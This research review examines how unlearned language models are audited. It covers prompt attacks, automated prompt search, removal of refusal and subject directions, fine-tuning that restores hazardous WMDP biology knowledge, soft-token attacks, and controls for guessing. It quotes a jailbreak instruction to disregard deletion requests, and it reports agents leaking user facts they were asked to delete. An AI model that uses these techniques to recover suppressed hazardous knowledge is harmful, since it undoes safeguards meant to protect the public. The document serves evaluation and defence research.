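Training on sentences may teach a model to withhold facts in a certain kind of text, while training on a name ties the change to something that appears in almost every question. This can't be the whole explanation, because RMU applied to names and Yamashita and colleagues' own method both left the models more exposed to adversarial questions. Their method makes the activations for a person's name resemble those for invented people. It had the lowest scores of all, but on Llama its score still rose from 37.9 on direct questions to 56.3 on adversarial ones.

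### Filler text and appeals to authority

Some prompts recover knowledge without giving the model a role. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, were among the first to test unlearned models with a range of such prompts. They concluded that neither RMU nor an older method called LLMU truly removed the knowledge. Their strongest evidence came from training rather than prompting, since the hazardous abilities returned when they trained the unlearned models further on harmless data.

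Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, based their prompts on that study. They tested eight unlearning methods across three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3), using the biology questions from WMDP. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put unrelated English, Latin or Hindi text before the questions. They also tried adding five worked examples, but none of their prompts assigned a role.

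The irrelevant Hindi text had an unusually large effect on the ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) model, raising its accuracy to 57.3 percent. That model averaged about 30 percent across all the rephrased questions, and the original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5 percent. Measured from the ELM model's average, the Hindi text recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

The Hindi text can't have raised accuracy mainly by overcoming refusals, because the ELM model already replied with one of the four letters about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy was also high when Jang and colleagues checked which letter the model assigned the highest probability, whatever it wrote. This is stronger evidence than any role-play result so far that a prompt can work by being unlike the ones used in unlearning. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough, however, because the English and Latin text had no comparable effect.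 Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi is divided into tokens might disrupt what ELM had learned, but they leave this to future work.

None of the other seven methods showed a similar recovery. RMU and two others resisted the prompts without much loss of general ability. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, and the remaining three also resisted them but scored lower on a general-knowledge test, so part of their resistance may come from damage to the model. Even RMU's resistance to these prompts doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, given what Doshi and Stickland found when they retrained an RMU model on harmless data.

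Auditors can also mistake a change in the format of a model's replies for recovered knowledge. Only about 40 percent of RMU's replies were a single letter, and about 40 percent of those letters were correct. Jang and colleagues scored every other reply at 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. A prompt could therefore raise the model's measured accuracy just by getting it to write a letter every time, without making it any better at the questions. Jang and colleagues think this explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

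Appeals to authority come closer to role-play. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), Shah and Le compared original questions with versions framed to persuade through authority, logic or emotion. The table gives the percentages for the original question, then for the authority framing.

| Subject and unlearning method | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
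| Harry Potter, keyword replacement | 7.0 → 13.7 | 11.7 → 12.7 | 25.3 → 37.0 | 23.7 → 18.3 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent with penalty | 4.3 → 20.7 | 9.0 → 25.3 | 16.0 → 33.0 | 16.0 → 31.7 |
| Politics, keyword replacement | 6.0 → 5.7 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 38.0 → 43.0 | 30.3 → 48.7 |
| Politics, gradient ascent with penalty | 4.7 → 9.7 | 6.0 → 19.3 | 20.0 → 34.0 | 19.7 → 36.3 |

The authority framing raised 14 of the 16 scores, including all eight for gradient ascent. AOA mostly lowered the scores of gradient-ascent models in Chen and colleagues' audit, but the authority framing's results show that extra text doesn't always confuse models trained this way.

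Smaller models seem more susceptible only if the gain is measured as a ratio. Averaged over the four rows, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12.5 percent, while the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose by about half, from 22.4 to 33.8 percent. The larger model gained more in percentage points. The smallest model also belongs to a different family from the other three, so its behaviour may have nothing to do with size.

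Authority prompts might succeed because their wording contains better cues, rather than because they invoke authority. Shah and Le computed an "entanglement" score from each prompt's wording alone, and the authority framings had the highest average, followed by the logical ones, the original questions and the emotional ones. This ranking would fit that explanation if a high score means that the wording calls up more concepts related to the answer. Role-play prompts that name the subject, such as the two Harry Potter prompts in Lynch and colleagues' study, could also succeed because of the cues they contain.

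### Agents that should delete a memory

Researchers have since used role-play to test a different kind of forgetting. Many AI agents keep notes about their users in a store outside the model, and a user may ask the agent to delete some of them. Deleting notes doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), Xie, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 deletion requests, then tried to recover the deleted facts.

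They asked for each fact in five ways. In the role-play question, they tell the agent that it is the user's personal assistant, with full access to the user's records, and ask for the fact to fill in a form. In a separate jailbreak question, they tell it to disregard earlier requests to delete anything. The other three are an indirect question, a yes-or-no guess at the fact, and a question that requires combining related facts.

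Every conversation also has a control version in which small talk replaces the request to forget. The agent gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack extracted the fact from the control version. This prevents a system that never stored the fact from getting credit for forgetting it. A low score can therefore mean either that the attacks worked after the deletion request or that they didn't work even on the control. The table gives the percentage of attacks for which the agent got credit.

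| System and model | Indirect | Role-play | Jailbreak | Yes or no | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Luna | 30.1 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
| Whole transcript in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 31.1 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 30.6 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.4 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

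Role-play did not produce the lowest score for any of the 19 combinations of memory system and model. The ranking of the attacks depended on what had happened to the fact. When the whole transcript is in the prompt, nothing has been deleted, and the model can only follow the user's instruction to withhold the fact. This setup is the closest equivalent to refusal-based unlearning, and the command to disregard the instruction worked best there. Mem0 can delete notes but usually kept the ones it was asked to remove, and an indirect question was enough to retrieve them. An auditor who used only the role-play question would have found many leaks in every system, but would have missed how much more readily GPT-5.6-Luna leaked under a direct override.

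The systems were generally poor at forgetting. No system passed all of Xie and colleagues' tests on more than 1.5 percent of the requests. Because so little was deleted, the benchmark provides little evidence about which prompt would work best against a system that had properly removed a fact.

### Searching for a prompt that works

All these prompts were fixed in advance. An attacker can also adjust the prompt to each reply, and a program can do this thousands of times. Yuan and colleagues had already built one automated attack on unlearned models. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, use a search modelled on evolution, in which the most promising prompts survive and give rise to new ones. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrites the questions and another judges the replies. For TOFU the search runs as follows:

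1. The rewriter receives the plain question, the correct answer and the score of the current prompt, and writes 1,500 variations. Its instructions suggest techniques such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and forbid it to include the answer.
2. The unlearned model replies to each variation.
3. The judge compares the reply with the correct answer, gives it a score from 0 to 1 and decides whether it reveals the answer.
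4. If a reply reveals the answer, the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the 20 highest-scoring prompts and has the rewriter produce 80 variations of each.

Three smaller rounds follow, for a total of up to 4,220 variations per question. The score also determines how much the rewriter should change. It should abandon the approach after a low score, keep the idea but rephrase it after a middling one, and only polish the wording after a high one.

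The search does not need the judge for WMDP. The program reads the probabilities that the unlearned model assigns to the four answer letters, and the search succeeds once the correct letter has the highest probability.

The table compares three ways of testing the same models: asking the plain question once, asking it 1,000 times with random variation in the replies, and running the search. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which at least one reply succeeded. The TOFU models had one billion parameters, had unlearned a tenth of the authors, and were tested on the 400 questions about those authors. The WMDP models were versions of Llama-3-8B and were tested on 100 biology questions.

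| Unlearning | TOFU, asked once | TOFU, 1,000 times | TOFU, search | WMDP, asked once | WMDP, 1,000 times | WMDP, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 0.5 | 3.25 | 22 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0 | 4.75 | 22 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 45.25 | 60 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
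| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30 | – | – | – |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 | – | – | – |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |

UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a version of itself in which the correct words have lower scores.

SimNPO's 60 percent is the highest figure on TOFU, but repeating the plain question already reached 45.25 percent. Rewriting the question mattered much more for the two refusal-based methods. Repeating it a thousand times got past the trained "I don't know" on fewer than 5 percent of the questions, while the search succeeded on 22 percent. The search had up to four times as many attempts, but this probably explains little of the difference, because going from 500 repetitions to 1,000 added four points for SimNPO and at most one for any other method on TOFU.

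Trying many prompts seems to have contributed more than refining them. When Rybak and colleagues compared search schedules on a SimNPO model, most successes came in the early rounds. A schedule with few rounds and many variations succeeded on 47.5 percent of the questions, and one with many rounds and few variations succeeded on 51 percent. In the first round, every variation starts from the same plain question, so the program does little more than paraphrase it.

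We also don't know how much role-play contributed, because the results aren't broken down by technique. Rybak and colleagues print four prompts that succeeded on TOFU, none of which demands that the model obey. One asks the model to imagine that it is the author in question, another requests a fictional diary entry, a third poses a hypothetical, and the fourth just rewords the question in a florid style.

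The diary example shows how much the effects of unlearning can depend on wording. The RMU model answered a plain question about an invented author with a string of capital letters, but produced a fluent sentence when asked what the author might write in a diary. The model could still write fluently, so a tester who used only the plain question would have mistaken the gibberish for thorough forgetting.

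The usual measures of unlearning did not predict how often the search would succeed. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had similar ordinary accuracy (27 and 25 percent) and relearned the material at similar rates when retrained on it. Yet the search succeeded on 60 percent of questions for NPO and 33 percent for SimNPO. On TOFU the order was reversed. Rybak and colleagues conclude that resistance to adversarial prompts is a separate property that developers need to test directly. That conclusion is sound as a claim about how a model behaves under attack, but the search is a weaker measure of what the model still knows.

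### Hints, guesses and changed questions

The rewriter in the TOFU tests has the answer and sometimes includes it, despite a rule against doing so. In one printed example, the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and the original question is where she grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. In the first successful rewrite, the model is told to imagine that it is Ameen, reflecting on a childhood in Karachi, and is asked how her surroundings shaped her approach to writing about geology. The model only had to add a description of the landscape. It mentioned the coast, mountains and deserts, which could have come from text about the real city.

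The unlearned model had also named the city without the search, answering "Karachi, Pakistan" to the plain question, but the judge scored that reply 0.20 and didn't count it as a leak. Rybak and colleagues present the example as evidence that the search can make up for a judge that is too strict. This is fair, since the model had evidently kept the fact. But it also means the figures for plain questions are too low in at least some cases, which exaggerates the improvement from searching.

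The other three printed examples of successful prompts don't contain the answer, but they make it easier to guess. The original question about Behrouz Rohani was which genre he specialises in, and the stored answer is Star Wars. The rewritten question was which "universe" his writing enchants, which narrows the possibilities considerably. For Rajeev Majumdar, the model had to propose a setting for a fictional world inspired by his novels, and it chose a South Asian country. Someone who had never heard of Majumdar might do the same based on his name. The third prompt requested a diary entry about how the writer Nikolai Abilov explores his identity and the challenges in his community. The model replied that he belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, which was correct but not hard to guess. Prompts that invite fiction encourage a model to make up details, and with thousands of attempts some of those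 details will match the stored answers.

The score for guessing on a multiple-choice test is known, but it assumes a single attempt. The search counts a question as a success if any one of up to 4,220 rewrites puts the correct letter first, and a suitable change of wording could push a model with no knowledge towards that letter. The rewriter's instructions encourage this by calling for keywords unique to the correct answer and a scenario that makes the strongest wrong option impossible. Unlike the instructions for TOFU, they contain no rule against giving the answer away.

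Some of the rewrites also change the question. Of the three printed WMDP examples, one keeps its original meaning, and the probability of the correct letter rises from 0.11 to 0.77. Another originally asks whether a procedure could work in some case, and the rewrite asks whether it would work in every case. The third originally asks which option would have the worst effect, and the rewrite asks which would have the least effect on a different process. The program still scores the reply against the answer to the original question, so a model that changes its choice may be responding sensibly to the new question without having recovered any forgotten knowledge.

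Rybak and colleagues required the TOFU judge to reject partial names and vague resemblances, and to decide against a leak when uncertain. An expert checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and found no false positives among the highest scores. The researchers also report a case in which the judge was wrong. The stored answer was that no public information existed about an author's next book. The unlearned model made up a title, and the judge counted this as a leak for the plain question and for repeated sampling, but not for the search. The researchers think the judge's errors mostly make the success rates too low. They may be right about whether replies match the stored answers, but strict judging doesn't show whether the model remembered an answer, guessed it or took it from the prompt.

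Running the same search on a reference model never trained on the benchmark data could have helped to tell these apart, because any successes would show how much the hints and the number of attempts achieve without any knowledge of the authors. Rybak and colleagues report no such test for either benchmark. Comparing the unlearned models with each other is no substitute, because they differ in how readily they guess. A model trained to answer "I don't know" will guess less often than one that answers everything, and a model that answers a plain question with only blank lines, as the gradient-difference model did, may be too damaged to guess well. The 22 percent for refusal-based unlearning and the 60 percent for SimNPO could therefore reflect differences both in how readily the models guess and in how much knowledge they retain.

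## Experiments inside the model: is forgotten knowledge hidden behind refusal?

When a role-play prompt recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. Researchers who have the weights can remove a direction from the model's activations, or train the model briefly on something unrelated, and see whether the forgotten answers return. Neither step is meant to supply the missing facts, so a higher score suggests that the model still had them.

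A participant in a project programme run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, ran three tests of this kind in 2026 and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The tests used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to unlearn the biology part of WMDP. Three used RMU, NPO and gradient difference, one each. Two more, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, used variants designed to survive later training. Only the sixth, IDK-AP, was trained to refuse, by saying "I don't know".

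### Removing the refusal direction

If refusal is hiding an unlearned model's knowledge, removing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. The test works only if the direction controls refusal, so the researcher first checked each candidate direction on harmful requests not used to compute it.

Only ILU-RMU passed. Removing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero, but its accuracy on the biology questions did not rise. The 95 percent confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Unlearning had lowered this model's accuracy by about 39 points, so undoing its refusals could have restored at most about 4 percent of the loss.

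This result is clear but unsurprising, because nobody had trained ILU-RMU to refuse biology questions. WMDP is also a forced-choice test, so if ILU-RMU's knowledge had only been hidden behind refusal, the model would probably have scored well above 34 percent before any intervention on its refusals.

The results from the other five models were inconclusive. Removing the direction from the RMU model only partly reduced its refusals. The gradient-difference model and both NPO models produced text too incoherent to interpret. IDK-AP would have been the decisive case, but it had no working direction to find or remove because it no longer refused any harmful requests. The original Llama refused 98 percent of them.

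It is unclear why training a model to say "I don't know" would stop it refusing harmful requests. Unlearning can affect refusals when it uses the refusal direction. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a method that added this direction made models refuse harmless instructions, and one that removed it stopped them refusing harmful ones. Using random directions instead had little effect on refusals.

### Removing a direction tied to the subject

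The second test, from Arditi and Chughtai's *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), removes a different direction, which represents how unlearning changed the model's handling of one subject. They spent a few days comparing Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. They ran hazardous prompts through both models and subtracted one average activation from the other to estimate the direction of the noise that RMU adds when the model processes text on a forgotten subject.

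Removing the direction made the replies coherent again and recovered about 71 percent of the lost accuracy in biology and 45 percent in computer security. The replies still differed from the original model's, and Arditi and Chughtai attributed the remaining loss to a deeper kind of unlearning.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) computed a separate direction for every layer of the same RMU model. Removing all of these directions raised the model's biology score from 29.9 to 64.7 percent, just above the original model's 64.4. Removing a single direction from every layer raised it only to 54.2 percent, close to the result of Arditi and Chughtai. Their experiment had left some of the knowledge unrecovered because its intervention was too crude, and the same could be true of any test that recovers only part of the lost performance.

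The 2026 project applied the single-direction test to its six models. The table also gives results for the project's third test, further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original Llama scored 73.2 percent. The figures in brackets show the share recovered.

| Model | Biology score before | Subject direction removed | After mathematics training | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after training |
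|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28 | 53.9 (57%) | 69.5 (92%) | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34 | 57.9 (61%) | 57.8 (61%) | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 27 | 56.4 (64%) | 49.3 (48%) | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35 | 42.1 (19%) | 40.4 (14%) | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| NPO-ILU | 27 | no confirmed gain | 44.3 (37%) | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26 | no confirmed gain | 54.1 (59%) | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The most useful comparison is in ILU-RMU, where removing the refusal direction recovered nothing and removing the subject direction recovered 61 percent of the loss. Random directions and a matched control had no significant effect on any model, and general knowledge scores stayed flat, so the gains came from these particular directions.

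The NPO model's 64 percent shows only that it ranked the answer letters better, because it still wrote incoherent text whatever the question. For the four models not based on RMU, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method and reported the best, which probably exaggerates their gains somewhat. This matters most for IDK-AP, which gained only seven points.

Using the original model to help compute a direction is very unlikely to have put the answers back, because the same few vectors were used for more than a thousand different questions. Łucki and colleagues also found directions using only the RMU model, by comparing its activations on forget-set text and ordinary text. These recovered less, but still brought the score to between 52.5 and 54.6 percent.

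*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same objection on TOFU. The researchers computed a correction from a model that had unlearned a different set of invented authors, so the correction contained no facts about the authors they tested. Adding it to the unlearned model's activations still brought back forgotten facts, and a control recovered much less. The researchers chose the strength that worked best, so the result is an upper limit on what this correction can extract.

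### Training on something unrelated

Łucki and colleagues, like Doshi and Stickland, trained unlearned models further on harmless data. They used as few as ten samples from WMDP's retain set, which covers general biology. The table compares this with removing the directions and with adding a prefix found by automated search. They also included a DPO model as an example of ordinary safety training. It had learned to prefer refusals over correct answers on the forgotten subject.

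| Model | Biology score before | Directions removed | Ten samples of other biology | Optimised prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 46.0 |
| DPO towards refusals | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 49.0 |

A thousand samples restored all three models completely. Ten samples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, but general biology is close enough to the forgotten subject to help a model reason its way to some answers. The samples for NPO and DPO were also multiple-choice questions, which may have retaught those models to pick a letter.

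The mathematics training in the 2026 project avoids the first problem, since arithmetic word problems contain no biology. The RMU model's score still rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. This is the strongest result in the project. The gradient-difference model's gain is much weaker evidence because its general knowledge score started at the level of random guessing and more than doubled. The training had evidently restored general ability that the model had lost, and any improvement in biology could be part of that recovery.

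*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a third version of the test. The researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts with RMU, then retrained it on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They had split the facts so that the two parts revealed little about each other. When the facts were dates of twentieth-century events, accuracy on the held-out part rose from 33.0 to 64.3 percent. Zheng and colleagues had already recovered facts about invented people in much the same way.

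Some forgetting may still be irreversible. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) sorts forgetting by whether further training can reverse it and whether it damages the rest of the model. Irreversible forgetting without wider damage was exceptionally hard to achieve, but the researchers found one case that seemed to qualify. IDK-AP's small gains could mean that it had lost more than the other models, but its general knowledge score was also low, and perhaps neither test suited it.

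### Reading the recovered answers

A model can choose the right letter without being able to explain why. The 2026 project therefore had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out answers to questions they had got right only after the subject direction was removed. For comparison, the researcher also read their answers to questions they had got right both before and after.

| Model and answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter, but the text does not support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
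|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The recovered shares of 57 and 61 percent therefore overstate how much usable knowledge returned.

They may not overstate it by as much as the 40 percent suggests. Even among the answers that had been right throughout, only about 60 percent had sound reasoning, and contradictory or incoherent text was just as common for RMU. In the original Llama, only about 7 percent of answers were contradictory. Much of the bad reasoning therefore reflects damage to the models' writing that removing one direction did not repair, so a model could know a fact and still explain it badly.

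The samples were also small. The percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 answers, and with groups that size the true figure behind the 40 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent. The researcher read even fewer of the answers given after the mathematics training, knowing which model had written each one, and saw a similar pattern. Much of the rise to 69.5 percent may therefore be the same hollow improvement.

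### Models that were taught to refuse

Because IDK-AP is unusable, the best evidence on refusal-based unlearning comes from other experiments. When Łucki and colleagues removed the directions from their DPO model, it recovered more than 60 percent of what it had lost. But they had computed these directions by comparing the model with its original on the forgotten subject, so the directions captured everything that training had changed. DPO had rewarded refusals and penalised the correct options, and the penalty is why the model scored so badly on a test that allowed no refusals. The recovery could come from undoing either effect.

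They also discovered by accident that the effect of the training depended on the format of the prompt. A DPO model trained only on prompts with the chat template's markers scored 28.7 percent with them and 46.8 percent without them. Another, trained only on prompts without the markers, scored 26.2 percent without them and 38.2 percent with them. The original model scored about the same in both formats. The change of format weakened the unlearning even though it assigned no role, as the Hindi filler text did with ELM.

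LUNAR, an unlearning method, provides the clearest case of knowledge hidden behind an "I don't know". It alters one layer so that the model says it doesn't know when asked about the forget set. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* (2026), which came out of the same BlueDot programme, tests LUNAR on a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned facts about invented legal contracts. The author averaged the activations for questions about the forgotten facts that the model declined, subtracted the average for other questions that it answered, and removed the resulting direction. Correct answers rose from about 5 to 45 percent. When the author used the original weights to find the altered direction exactly, the figure rose to 100 percent, so the facts had survived intact.

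The two experiments removed different directions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the ILU-RMU result. ILU-RMU's direction came from harmful and harmless requests, while LUNAR's came from declined and answered questions. All the declined questions were about the forgotten contracts, so LUNAR's direction could represent the refusal, the subject or both. Removing too little or too much of it produced wrong answers or garbage. LUNAR also concentrates its change in one layer, which makes that change unusually easy to reverse, and facts about invented contracts may be simpler to recover than facts from pretraining.

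Whether removing the safety refusal direction would have been a fair test of IDK-AP, if the model had still had one, depends partly on how similar safety refusals are to "I don't know" responses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 matched sets of prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. They differed mainly in the last layers, where the "I don't know" direction became associated with words about uncertainty and the safety direction with words about law and privacy.

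A classifier trained to spot safety refusals in that model also classified 85 percent of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 59 percent of the safety cases correctly. The safety direction would therefore probably have been a reasonable but incomplete test. However, Son and colleagues' "I don't know" prompts mostly concerned invented or unsupported things, which the model really didn't know about. A trained denial of something the model does know may work differently.

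A useful control would be to make an ordinary model refuse without removing any knowledge, then check whether the tests distinguish it from an unlearned model. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) includes controls of this kind for a model that handles images as well as text.

### Looking for the subject without an attack

All these tests change the model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried instead to measure whether it still represents the forgotten subject. They took a question $q_i$ about Harry Potter, say, and wrote $K$ versions $a_i^{(k)}$ with the identifying names replaced. They then subtracted the average activations for the altered versions from those for the original:

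$$\Delta v_i=h(q_i)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h\left(a_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The subtraction should cancel the grammar of the question and leave whatever the name contributes. Peleg and colleagues expect the differences from many questions to point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues' activation perturbation uses a similar difference, with random noise in place of a new name.

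In ten models, the differences for Harry Potter were consistently more aligned than those for TOFU's invented authors. But TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 100 questions in this comparison must have covered at least five authors. Differences for several authors might be less aligned than those for one series of books, even if the model knew about every author.

The results on unlearned models don't depend on that comparison. Gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B's score on forgotten material to zero but left two of the main measures of alignment almost unchanged. RMU altered the geometry more but did not erase it. These results agree with the finding that both kinds of unlearning leave traces in the model. However, a stable pattern around a name doesn't show that the model can still retrieve particular facts.

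The measure also does not give a single score for how recoverable the knowledge is. Across about 45 unlearned models, more scattered differences correlated with less recovery from worked examples (−0.51) but, on a related measure, with more recovery from altering the activations (+0.48). Peleg and colleagues did not test role-play, so it is unclear whether more scattered differences would go with more or less recovery from an obedient-agent prefix.

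### Why a role-play prompt can miss what remains

RMU shows how knowledge can survive without being hidden behind a refusal. Łucki and colleagues found that particular words trigger the noise, which affects every later token. When they asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer" and soon began repeating fragments. It never refused to answer. A prefix demanding obedience would not remove the word "bacteria" from the question, so the noise would still start.

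Their informal trials with simple prompts support this. Paraphrases, translations, examples and changes to the chat markers did not significantly improve the RMU model's replies. Even when given the beginning of a correct answer, the model still produced incoherent text. Jang and colleagues also found that RMU resisted their prompts. But RMU lost most of its effect when researchers removed a few directions or trained the model on arithmetic.

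Some prompts do work on RMU. The automated search raised its score to 53.9 percent with text alone, although finding that text required access to the model's internals and a copy of the original model. Łucki and colleagues also found that some prefixes restored fluent conversation but produced confident wrong answers, while the most accurate prefixes did not always produce readable text. An auditor who reads only the replies could therefore mistake a fluent guess for recovered knowledge, or overlook knowledge that the model can't put into readable text.

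A role-play audit of an RMU model could therefore find a recovered share near zero even when brief training would restore 92 percent of the lost score. This is an inference from separate experiments, since the 2026 project did not test its six models with a role-play prefix. Running that test on the same models, and counting refusals, would show directly how much of what the internal tests recovered can also be recovered with a prompt.

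## Controls that separate recovered knowledge from guessing and leakage

A correct answer is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the model could not easily have produced it some other way. The rewritten questions in Rybak and colleagues' search sometimes revealed the answer. Other audits have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The clearest case is an attack that can make a model write anything.

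### An attack that can force any text

Soft tokens are adjustable lists of numbers that SoftGCG uses in place of words. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the researchers added soft tokens to a question and adjusted them for up to 3,000 steps, stopping if the model gave the stored answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of tokens, up to 16. Forgotten answers should be harder to force, so a model should need more tokens after unlearning than it did before.

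The table shows the average number of soft tokens needed per TOFU answer.

| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Then trained to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Then gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Then NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |

No two models with the same architecture differed significantly, including models produced by four additional unlearning methods. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to extract every answer. The attack extracted facts about the invented authors just as easily from a Llama 2 model that had never been trained on them.

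These comparisons are weak on their own because the number of tokens varied so much between questions that the tests could have missed a modest difference. In a much stronger experiment, the researchers generated strings of random characters and searched for soft tokens that would make the model write them. A single token could produce 150 characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and ten could produce more than 400. The model could not have remembered newly generated strings, so the optimiser, which had each string as its target, must in effect have written it into the tokens.

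The soft-token test gave the right verdict, since WHP did still know about Harry Potter, but it was invalid because it would have given the same verdict even if WHP had forgotten. In early trials, the same researchers found that WHP revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased the questions by hand and used the chat format.

### How much a prompt can carry

Prompts made of real words are weaker, but a long optimised one can still carry a lot of information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* estimates that a prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits. Encoding the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. Łucki and colleagues' optimised prefix was 100 tokens long and raised the RMU model's accuracy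 to nearly 55 percent on a test of about that size, so in principle the prefix could have contained the answers.

Łucki and colleagues' prefix probably didn't contain many of the test answers, because they optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which gave the search little opportunity to learn the answers to the rest. The paper's supporting experiment used Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers trained a copy of the model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used the copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. Adding this prefix to the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The researchers conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the score would also have risen if the prefix had only made the small model better at multiple-choice tests. A search without the memorising copy could have distinguished between these explanations, but the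 researchers don't report one.

By the same arithmetic, a short, fixed role-play prefix is much safer. An instruction to obey contains no facts about the forgotten subject, so information about the answers can enter only through the auditor's choice of wording. An auditor who tries eight wordings and reports the best one adds at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits over the whole test. Rybak and colleagues' search could choose among 4,220 rewrites for every question, which can add up to 12 bits per question. Two bits are enough to identify one option out of four.

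Even if a model has forgotten everything, a fixed prefix can raise its score by encouraging guesses or longer replies, or by naming the subject. The prefix can also change the format of the reply, which can affect the score. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that a model given an optimised prefix scored 53.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions when its answer was taken to be the letter it gave the highest probability, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. An auditor should therefore use the same scoring format for every prompt, and preferably score each prompt both ways.

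### What a model can answer without the forget set

The answers to some questions are easier to guess than they seem. The same researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset and trained Phi-1.5, a small model older than the dataset, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although the researchers say those questions were about different people. GPT-4 invented all the fictional authors, so their biographies probably share patterns that make the answers easier to guess.

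Other correct answers come from general knowledge. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or books. One unlearned model still gave 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, but a question like that tests unlearning only if the date does not appear in the retain set, the material the model is supposed to keep. They extracted individual facts from the forget and retain sets and found that about a third of the facts in the forget set also appeared in the retain set. Counting these shared facts raised the average ROUGE score from 19.7 to 26.1 percent, so they accounted for about a quarter of the apparent leakage. The overlap is approximate because it is based on exact matches between facts that another model had extracted.

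The best control for both guessing and leakage is a reference model that was never trained on the facts being tested, because its correct answers can come only from guessing, general knowledge or hints in the prompt. For TOFU, this reference takes little compute to make, because the model learned about the fictional authors in brief extra training. For facts learned in pretraining, it would require a full training run, and nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without text about Harry Potter. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluations of modern models therefore rely on proxies.

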